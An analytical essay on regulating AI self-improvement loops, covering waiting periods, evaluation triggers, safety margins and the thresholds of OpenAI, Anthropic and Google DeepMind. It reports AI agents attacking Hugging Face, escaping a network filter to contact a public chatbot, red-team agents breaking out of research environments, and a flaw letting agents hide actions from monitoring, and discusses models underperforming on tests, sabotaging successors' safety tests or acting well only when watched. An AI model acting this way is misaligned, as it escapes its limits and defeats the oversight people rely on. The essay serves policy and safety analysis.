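Suppose each new model takes 180 units of research. A developer works on the first at 1 unit a day, so it arrives on day 180. Each new model doubles the speed of research once the developer is allowed to use it. Until then, research continues at the old speed.

Under a 90-day wait, the first new model cannot help until day 270. By then, the developer has done 90 of the 180 units for the second model. The other 90 take 45 days at the doubled speed, so the second model arrives on day 315 instead of day 270 without a wait. The second model cannot help until day 405, and by then the developer has finished the third.

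| Wait after training | Second new model | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 270 | Day 315 | Day 338 |
| 14 days | Day 277 | Day 329 | Day 359 |
| 60 days | Day 300 | Day 375 | Day 420 |
| 90 days | Day 315 | Day 405 | Day 450 |

The 90-day wait delays the second model by only 45 days, because the developer keeps working at half the speed that the new model would allow. More generally, if a new model makes research g times as fast, a wait of w days delays the next model by

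> delay = w × (1 − 1/g)

provided the developer does not finish the next model before the wait ends. If g is 2, a 90-day wait costs 45 days per model, and if g is 1.1, it costs about 8.

The rule has much less effect on a weak loop. If each model adds only 10% to the speed of research, the third model arrives on about day 492 without a wait and day 509 with a 90-day wait. That is a delay of about 16 days, compared with 90 days for the strong loop. As with a research-model cap, a developer that doubts its loop is strong would expect to lose little time under the rule, so a company's reluctance to wait 90 days is weak evidence that it expects its newest models to help a great deal.

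A waiting period also limits how many models the developer can finish in a given time. Without one, the strong loop needs 180 days for the first model, then 90, 45, 22.5 and so on. These times add up to 360 days, so in theory the developer would finish infinitely many models by day 360.

Any fixed wait, even one day, rules this out. Under a 90-day wait, the developer cannot use a model it finishes during a given 90-day period until that period is over. Its speed during the period is therefore limited by the best model that existed at the start, so it can finish only a finite number of models. The same is true of every later 90-day period, so the number of models never becomes infinite.

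Growth can still become enormous. In the strong loop with a 90-day wait, the developer has built 3 new models by day 405, 5 by day 495, 11 by day 585 and 143 by day 675. Nobody could train 132 models in those last 90 days, and the time that training runs take would prevent infinite growth even without a law, as Forethought argued. In practice, a waiting period is valuable because it delays very fast growth. In this example, the delay is about three or four months by the fourth model.

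### The nine-month rule

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait. Developers could use a model to help with AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since its training. The group calls nine months a best guess and has examined the idea in less depth than its proposed limits on compute.

If nine months is counted as 270 days, the third model in the strong loop would arrive on day 495 under the rule, on day 315 with no wait, and on day 540 if new models never helped with research. The rule would cancel 180 of the 225 days that AI saves. In the weak loop, it would delay the third model by only about 39 days. This fits one of the group's main arguments for the rule, that it has the largest effect where a loop is fast and therefore most dangerous, so people who doubt that loops can run away have less reason to oppose it.

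A waiting period would also probably let the public use a model before it started improving its successors. At present the order is often reversed, as it was with the unreleased models behind Anthropic's recent speed-up. Those models finished training between July and October 2026, so a nine-month rule would have kept them out of AI research until between April and July 2027. If Anthropic had released them in the meantime, customers and independent researchers could have found their faults, and governments would have had more warning of the models' capabilities. The rule would not require a company to release anything, but a company that cannot use its best model for research has a stronger reason to earn money from it.

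The rule would also postpone the danger of sabotage, as a research-model cap would. Nine months is long enough for a thorough inspection, while two weeks is probably not. A model that kept its harmful aims hidden could still act on them once the waiting period ended.

Despite these advantages, a waiting period would leave a developer's researchers with worse tools than its customers have, and the rule, like any research-model cap, would have to cover those customers too. These drawbacks would matter more with a longer wait.

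### Ways around a waiting period

Amodei himself doubted this kind of rule in September, when he wrote that limits on using AI to improve AI may be easier to circumvent than assessments of how a model behaves, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Some ways around a waiting period are technical, but the easiest exploit its wording.

Lawmakers might define "significantly greater capabilities" as a gain of 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which case an error of a point or two could decide whether a model has to wait. A general index could also miss gains in AI research skills. A model might score only 2 points higher overall but be far better at designing experiments, and the developer could immediately use it to improve the next model. A test of AI research skills would be more suitable, as long as the model does not deliberately underperform.

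Lawmakers would also have to choose what to compare a new model with. Comparing it with the best model in the industry would be easier on competition, but a company 8 points behind could use each new model to improve the next immediately until it had nearly caught up, and only the leaders would have to wait. Comparing it with the company's own previous model would make every company covered by the law wait, including those whose models add little danger.

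A developer could also improve its model in updates of 1 point each, none of which reaches the 5-point limit. As with a gain cap, the remedy is to measure each update against a fixed baseline, here the last model that completed a wait, so that the fifth update has to wait as well. A long training run also produces usable versions before it ends, and a developer could use one of these to improve the next model while the run continues. To prevent that, the ban would have to cover models during training, and each saved version would need its own waiting period.

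A rule based on age avoids most of these arguments, because every version of a model has a date. But a repair also produces a new version. Suppose a developer finds that the model it uses for research sometimes invents results, and trains the fault out. Under a strict nine-month rule, the developer could not use the repaired model for nine months but could keep using the faulty one. Lawmakers would presumably allow an exception for repairs, and developers would then be tempted to describe improvements as repairs.

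Waiting periods have a limited effect even when a developer fully obeys the rule, because research can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model of a rapid rise in AI capability, Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both are well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain. The estimates depend on the forecast's assumptions about how quickly AI takes over research, but the effect is small for the same reason in the simpler example above, where a 90-day wait delays a strong loop by only 45 days per model.

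Banning all AI help during the wait would make the delay longer, but it would also interrupt routine programming that companies have long used AI for. A longer wait would be less disruptive, but unused models can accumulate. In the 90-day example, the developer finishes its fourth model on day 450, while the third still has to wait until day 495. The developer then has two models more capable than any it may use for research. Thieves could steal them, and if the government suspended the rule in an emergency, the developer could start using the best one immediately.

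The exemption for safety work is the hardest part to get right. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety and which counts as capability, and the two do overlap. For example, a developer might ask its newest model to write a program that catches cheating during training. The program makes the next model more honest, but it also gives that model a more accurate training signal, which is likely to make it more capable. The developer could truthfully call this safety work even though it speeds up the loop in which each model improves the next.

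The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. It also suggests a compromise in which developers may use new models for safety research only on the share of compute whose results they must publish. Having no exemption would do little harm during a 14-day wait, but a nine-month wait would keep the most capable models out of safety research for most of a year, even though they might be the best tools for it.

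The exemption is also dangerous because safety work includes writing the tests for the next model and building the systems that monitor it, the tasks in which a model acting to influence its successor could do the most damage. Anthropic's version lets a new model start on them as soon as the company clears it for internal use, which could be well before the 14 days are over. The waiting period therefore offers little protection against this kind of sabotage, so protection depends almost entirely on how thorough the clearance is.

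## When a loop must stop and be tested

A waiting period does not require anyone to test a model, so lawmakers who want a test also need an evaluation trigger. They must choose which event forces the test and how far below the dangerous level of capability that event should come.

### Events that can force a test

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses | Who can see it fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
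| Elapsed time | A test every six months | Gradual gains, including those from better tools around an unchanged model | A burst of progress between two dates | Anyone with a calendar |
| Effective compute | A test at every fourfold increase | Fast progress in training, whether from chips or algorithms | Gains made outside training | The developer, and an inspector with access to its records |
| Stage of development | A test before a model's first internal use | A new model, before it can affect its successor | Improvements to a model already in use | Everyone at release, but only insiders at earlier stages |
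| Score on a cheap early test | A test once a model's prediction error falls below a set level | An unexpected jump, while training is still going on | Abilities that the score does not track | The developer, unless it shares the score |
| Incident | A test after an agent escapes its restricted environment | Failures that no tester thought to look for | Harm that nobody has noticed or that has yet to happen | The developer, and sometimes the victim |

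Release is the easiest stage to observe, but testing a loop then is late, since a company may already have used the model for months to help develop its successor. Testing before first internal use is better timed, as long as the rule defines "use". Otherwise a developer could let 200 researchers "try out" a new model on their real work and call that testing.

At the start of training there is no new model to test, so an assessor can examine only the training plan, the security of the computers and the behaviour of earlier models. That can still be enough to justify a delay. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining and that Amodei stressed no incident had prompted the decision. The company's smaller-scale internal research continued, so a halt at this stage delays the next big model but leaves much of the loop running.

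Amodei's legislative proposals would require companies to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it, and to disclose serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves more of the choice to companies. Those that sign it agree to run light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define and justify themselves. The code suggests basing the trigger points on time, training compute or stages of development, or on changes in who can use a model, how much compute it runs on and which tools it has. Companies must do a full risk assessment at least before they put a model on the European market. This leaves a gap for loops, because a model that a company keeps for its own research may never reach the market. Incidents are also triggers under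 the code, but what they trigger is a report. For example, if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it.

### How often the test comes round

Anthropic used to decide when to test its models using both time and effective compute. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on testing and safeguards, required a comprehensive assessment if effective compute had risen fourfold since the last one, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The second trigger covered some of the gains that a compute trigger misses.

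At an ordinary pace, these two conditions come round about equally often. Suppose a company's training compute grows 5 times a year and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the time it takes to grow fourfold is

> ln 4 / ln 15 = 0.51 years

or about six months.

They diverge when a loop speeds up. If, for illustration, AI made algorithmic progress ten times as fast, ten years of gains would arrive in one. Algorithms would become 3^10, or about 59,000, times as efficient in a year, and effective compute would grow about 295,000-fold. Nobody has observed growth this fast. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall pace had doubled. If that means two years of growth happen in one, effective compute would grow 225-fold a year.

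| Assumed pace | Growth in effective compute per year | Time between fourfold increases | Growth between six-monthly tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 15-fold | 187 days | 3.9-fold |
| Overall pace doubled | 225-fold | 93 days | 15-fold |
| Algorithmic progress ten times as fast | 295,000-fold | 40 days | 543-fold |

Even in the middle row, testing on fixed dates is a problem, because the six months between tests would bring as much growth as a year used to.

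The compute trigger adapts only if the developer notices that its algorithms are improving faster. If the developer keeps assuming a threefold gain each year when the true pace is that of the bottom row, it will believe that effective compute has quadrupled after six months, when the real increase is about 630-fold. An out-of-date estimate therefore makes a compute trigger work like a calendar trigger when the difference between them matters most. Developers would have to measure the efficiency of their algorithms often, and an inspector would have to check those measurements as well as the chips.

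A ten-week examination, as in the earlier example, would also be too slow for a trigger that fires every 40 days. If a rule required work to stop during each test, the loop would advance for 40 days and then pause for 70, averaging a little over a third of its unrestricted speed. Each fourfold step would take at least ten weeks however fast the loop became, so the trigger would also limit the loop's speed.

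When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it replaced its fourfold and six-month conditions with risk reports published every three to six months. These reports can consider all the company's models together, which is useful when several unreleased models contribute to the next one. But the schedule does not depend on how fast effective compute grows, and in the tenfold case it would grow about 23-fold in three months.

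### The safety margin

Suppose a danger begins at 185 points on a benchmark index, and the law requires special safeguards before any model gets there. The trigger for a full test has to sit lower than 185. The cheap test that sets it off may give too low a score, and the developer's models go on improving until someone acts on the full result. The margin needed is

> margin = e + r × (i + t + s)

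Here e is the possible error in the cheap test, and r is how many points the developer gains per month. The other three terms are delays in months: i is the interval between cheap tests, t is how long the full test takes, and s is the time needed to act on the result.

The hypothetical developer from earlier gains 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month. The cheap test is run monthly and could read 3 points too low. If the full test takes two and a half months and acting on it takes another two weeks, the total delay could be four months. The margin is therefore 3 + 1.25 × 4 = 8 points, and the trigger should be at 177.

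If AI's help then doubles the pace of growth, the margin becomes 3 + 2.5 × 4 = 13 points and the trigger should be at 172. A regulator who kept the old margin would be 5 points short. The calculation should therefore use the fastest plausible growth during the test, which may be well above last year's average.

Stopping work as soon as the trigger fires makes the margin much less sensitive to speed. The margin no longer has to cover growth during the full test and the response, so it is 4.25 points at the ordinary pace and 5.5 at the doubled pace. Each stop loses about three months of work, even when the test finds nothing wrong.

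The formula assumes smooth growth, but scores jump with each new model. At the doubled pace, each of this developer's models scores 10 points higher than the last. If its best model scored 176, just below a trigger at 177, the next could score 186 and pass both the trigger and the danger level. Either the margin must be at least as large as the biggest jump anyone expects from one model, or the developer must run the cheap test on unfinished versions during training.

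Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, included an explicit margin of this kind. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so that training could safely continue during testing. A model that fell just short of the threshold in one test could grow fourfold before the next, leaving room for a further 1.5-fold growth during testing. At 15-fold growth a year, that would take about 55 days. If algorithmic progress were ten times as fast, it would take 12 days, before any allowance for measurement error.

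### Early and late signals

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats tests of AI's research skills as leading indicators, because they show whether AI could take over research before it has done so. Records of how researchers spend their time, or of how often AI takes part in important decisions, are lagging indicators, which show how far automation has already gone.

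Leading indicators give people time to respond but can raise false alarms. For example, a model may do well on a research test but be of little use to a company's staff because of awkward software or slow approvals. Lagging indicators are harder to dismiss, but a halt based on them comes after the loop has changed. An early signal seems the better trigger for a compulsory test, even with some false alarms, because a test is much less disruptive than a long halt. Lawmakers would reasonably want stronger evidence before imposing a year-long halt.

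Chan and colleagues recommend reading several indicators together. For instance, they would be concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in AI's work. That combination could be a trigger. It would point to what they call an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Such a gap can open when a company cuts back on reviewers, even if its models have not improved.

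OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, can serve as a leading indicator during pretraining. The company reports its logarithm, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main set of test data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw much stronger abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another.

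Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be and thinks the company may not be testing for them. With a trigger at 0.70, testers would therefore know when to test but not which abilities to test for. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) also points out that the range is only an extrapolation. OpenAI linked the earlier abilities to their scores only in hindsight.

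A perplexity trigger avoids the problem of deciding how much of an acceleration is due to AI, because a model with a dangerous new ability needs a safety test regardless of what produced the ability. A cap on AI-attributable acceleration would require separating AI's contribution from other causes. For example, OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, and the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation.

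An incident is a late warning about the model that caused it, but it can be an early warning about that model's successors. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how a company may respond to such a warning.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

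A test result led to further restrictions. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI took until 1 September to conclude that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) suggests why confirmation can be slow. Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark for exploiting known security flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. The company therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts assessed Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Because OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out", it tightened security 25 days earlier than if it had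 waited for a firm answer. This is the reasoning behind a safety margin, although OpenAI did not express it as a number.

In the August post, OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company first wanted to use smaller runs to study how its models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not name a score that this evidence had to reach. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once it had stricter safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

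The same post described a standing incident trigger. If automated monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which is substantial but far cheaper than stopping everything.

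On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the company's network filter and contacted a public chatbot, although it was supposed to search only an offline copy of the web. The monitoring raised an alert, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Even when a company detects the right event, a run can continue for hours if nobody has made sure that the shutdown works.

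OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. News reports differ on the reason. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, links the decision to those government incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier. In its own report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI attributes the decision to the escape on 20 September. The report is more direct evidence, and its conditions for restarting fit that explanation. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

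OpenAI's red-teaming found flaws that would have stayed open if the company had repaired only the original gap. It set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days in that headline run from the original escape. The wider pause, announced on 25 September, lasted about six days.

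The public did not learn of the restart until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore decided when to stop, what to stop and whether it had met its own conditions for restarting.

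These pauses concerned hacking and containment. OpenAI did not make a restart depend on how much its models were speeding up work on their successors. A loop could accelerate for months without setting off this kind of trigger if there were no escape or break-in.

In its 30 November statement, OpenAI said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. The capability thresholds it proposed that day, unlike an incident trigger, would also hold back a participating rival whose agents had never escaped.

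## The self-improvement thresholds that AI companies have set

OpenAI paused work in 2026 because of hacking and escapes, but it also has a written threshold for self-improvement, as do Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three thresholds are in safety frameworks that the companies write, interpret and revise themselves.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for abilities that make an existing danger significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that create a new kind of danger.

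A model is High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model to its High security standard. If a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before using it internally on a large scale. The self-improvement entry lacks this requirement, which is odd because a self-improvement loop works through large-scale internal use. The framework partly fills this gap elsewhere by proposing a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High in any category.

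OpenAI's Critical level is for a model that can fully automate AI research and development. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes "a generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI has promised to respond by halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

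OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per step, which implies that a step took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would complete six or seven steps before meeting the lagging indicator, compared with one or two in the same period at the old pace.

The threshold also leaves unclear how much of the speed-up has to come from AI. The word "causing" suggests that the model must be responsible, but a comparison with 2024 would also include gains from extra staff and chips. If progress became five times as fast and AI accounted for only a threefold speed-up, OpenAI could argue either that it had to halt or that it didn't.

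To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff first run automated tests. A score set in advance suggests that the model has crossed it. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them, ask for a deeper investigation or recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. The rules also cover AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier.

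### Can anyone measure OpenAI's threshold?

The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that nobody can measure either indicator as written. OpenAI gives no benchmark or method for identifying a superhuman research scientist. For the lagging indicator, it does not define a generational improvement, explain how to tell whether two steps are equally large, or say how long "several months" is. The indicators therefore fail OpenAI's own framework, which requires every tracked category to be measurable.

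The leading indicator would be easier to fix. OpenAI could adapt the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which researchers graded an agent's attempts at their own unpublished questions. It might call an agent superhuman if reviewers who didn't know who wrote each paper preferred the agent's papers to those of leading scientists on most of 20 such questions. People could dispute the details, but they would know which result meets the definition.

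The post probably overstates its case on the lagging indicator when it suggests that a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement error. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that pretraining algorithms double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months. Suppose an inspector measured the pace in two periods with that much uncertainty and unrelated errors. A measured fivefold speed-up could then be anything from about 2.2 to 11 times, so the inspector could be confident that progress had sped up, but not that the speed-up had exceeded fivefold. A measured twofold speed-up could be anything from 0.9 to 4.5 times, which includes no speed-up. A high threshold is therefore easier to distinguish from normal progress, but it also allows much more progress before anyone has to stop.

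The post's other main objection is to that delay. At five times the 2024 pace, six months would bring two and a half years of progress (the post roughly estimates three) before the company had to halt. The leading indicator might not help, because a model that meets it already does research better than the best people.

Under its framework, OpenAI promises additional safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach the Critical level, as well as for those that have reached it. It could therefore act well before six months of fivefold progress had passed. But OpenAI makes the forecast itself, and the halt applies only at the Critical level.

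The post proposes that developers halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate has passed two months. That is the post's estimate of how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. This threshold is far more concrete than "superhuman", but "month" still needs a definition. Two months is about 330 working hours or 1,460 calendar hours, and at the post's assumed doubling time of 3.5 months, a model would pass the second limit more than seven months after the first. The scoring problems that gave GPT-5.6 Sol three very different horizons would also remain.

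The post's strongest objection is about independence. According to the post, the system card for GPT-5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a new model) lists outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. The framework lets OpenAI decide when a model warrants outside testing.

OpenAI did not reply in the comments under the post. In November it gave four organisations access to its internal systems, but none of the announced assignments is to measure how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. This work could help catch sabotage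 in a self-improvement loop.

METR based its estimate for Anthropic partly on staff interviews, which might be harder to repeat at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

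### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It began the update late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity two weeks later, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework.

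OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which include structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November.

Some of OpenAI's practices had changed by then. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The reviews assess whether protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, rather than how fast research is going. Oversight is partly discretionary, since the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" become involved.

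Astra gives some idea of how the promise to halt might work for self-improvement, because the framework's response to a Critical model is the same for both categories. After its August pauses, OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run four days before it declared Astra Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in April 2025 that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. In practice, OpenAI worked out what would be safe enough while it was preparing the model for release. If it halts for self-improvement, it could again set the standard for resuming only after it has stopped.

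*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its test for self-improvement is whether help from AI has at least doubled the pace of AI progress on a sustained basis. The test grew out of an older threshold for automated research, which Anthropic split into two levels in March 2025, according to its list of changes. The levels were the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research and the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning much faster growth in effective compute.

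The twofold limit is much lower than OpenAI's fivefold one, so it gives earlier warning. It counts only acceleration caused by AI, so someone has to estimate AI's share of the speed-up. The acceleration must also be sustained, so Anthropic's recent progress might not count if it was mostly a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, as one reading of METR's chart suggests.

Anthropic reported on its acceleration several times in 2026. In August, it estimated a speed-up of just below 2. About six weeks before METR's November report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. These figures are compatible because the Opus 5.5 figure is a lower bound.

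However, they are hard to compare with the threshold. METR's corresponding figure of 1.9 measures how much faster benchmark scores rose, whatever the cause. If the 1.7 also measures this, and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed for the current acceleration, AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.5 times. On these figures, Anthropic is still below its threshold.

Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This was her own reading of the report and the policy, not an official METR finding. The choice of baseline could explain part of the disagreement, since METR's comparison excludes the help AI was already giving before October 2025. But METR also warned, according to Infobae, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal.

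Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR, promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress inside the company. He said in a 5 November post, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the report would include where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

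Anthropic's old pledge would have required it to pause if it found that AI had doubled its pace and that its safeguards were not ready. The new policy lets it first consider how far ahead of its competitors it is. Because the leading American companies are often only months apart, Anthropic may rarely have a large enough lead to meet the condition for pausing. It is least likely to meet that condition in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

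Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its scaling policy as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has separate parts for recommendations to the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's safety work, and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review of those reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The case for taking competitors into account is that, as Anthropic argued in its June essay, whoever continues while others stop could take the lead. If the companies that continue are less careful, a pause by one company alone could make the world less safe.

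The critics answer that a company should do what safety requires, whatever its rivals do. Häggström says this about the longer waiting period. The post on OpenAI's red line similarly objects to an "escape hatch" in OpenAI's framework, a clause that lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable protection.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than that name suggests. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. If two companies had the same clause, they could not keep using it to undercut each other, because each would have to stay the safer of the two. A test of whether a company has a significant lead does not require the company to stay safer than its rivals.

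I find the critics more persuasive about what a threshold is for than about what Anthropic should do alone. A threshold that depends on what rivals do gives outsiders little idea of when the company will stop. But Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, which is a reason to put the obligation in law, where it would bind competitors too. Since dropping the pledge, the company has postponed its next pretraining run and adopted the 14-day rule, but it chose both delays itself and could presumably reverse them.

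### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind was the third frontier company to adopt a safety framework, in May 2024. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, sets "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research and development, its term for AI's work on AI.

Under the previous version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then set the critical level at the minimum abilities it would need to do so if nobody took precautions. For example, if a model could cause severe harm by sabotaging its successor's safety tests, staff would ask what skills it needed to tamper with them unnoticed. This method ties the threshold closely to a danger, but it depends heavily on staff's judgement about how the harm could happen.

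Version 3.1 puts automated research and misalignment in the same part of the framework, which makes sense because a misaligned model could sabotage the AI research it helps automate. Google DeepMind also added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. The one in this part covers stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's abilities to hide what it is doing and to understand its circumstances. A model with those abilities could behave well only when it knew someone was testing it, so reaching this level could give early warning that the other tests had become less reliable.

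An undated summary by the website ConductAtlas describes the response as stronger security and a safety case, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the case before general release. A self-improvement loop can start before general release, and the company's September 2025 version addressed this by extending the approach to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities, according to a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering.

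The Substack analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall, especially because of the tracked levels and a stricter security standard. But it says the new governance section is thin and the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

### The three compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
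| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | An agent's research ability, or the time needed for a generational improvement | AI-attributable acceleration | Capability in machine-learning research and development |
| Limit | Superhuman ability, or a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | A sustained doubling | The minimum ability with which a model could cause severe harm |
| Response | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Risk reports and a safety roadmap, with no unconditional pause | Stronger security and a safety case |
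| Decider | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee | Anthropic | A corporate governance body |
| Outside check | At OpenAI's discretion; none for this category in the GPT-5.5 system card | External review of risk reports, with redactions | Limited |

OpenAI promises the strictest response, but its threshold is very high. Anthropic has set a much lower threshold and no longer promises to stop when its systems reach it. If AI systems that improve AI tripled the pace of progress, they would be well past Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's lagging indicator, however long the faster pace lasted.

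Increasing the pace of progress fivefold may require much more capable AI than doubling it. If Redwood Research's guess about how staff productivity affects the pace is right, and the relationship follows a simple power law, AI would have to make staff about 6 times as productive to double the pace and more than 50 times as productive to increase it fivefold. The second figure is a long extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests that a company could automate most of its research and still be below OpenAI's lagging indicator.

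### Crossed thresholds and moved thresholds

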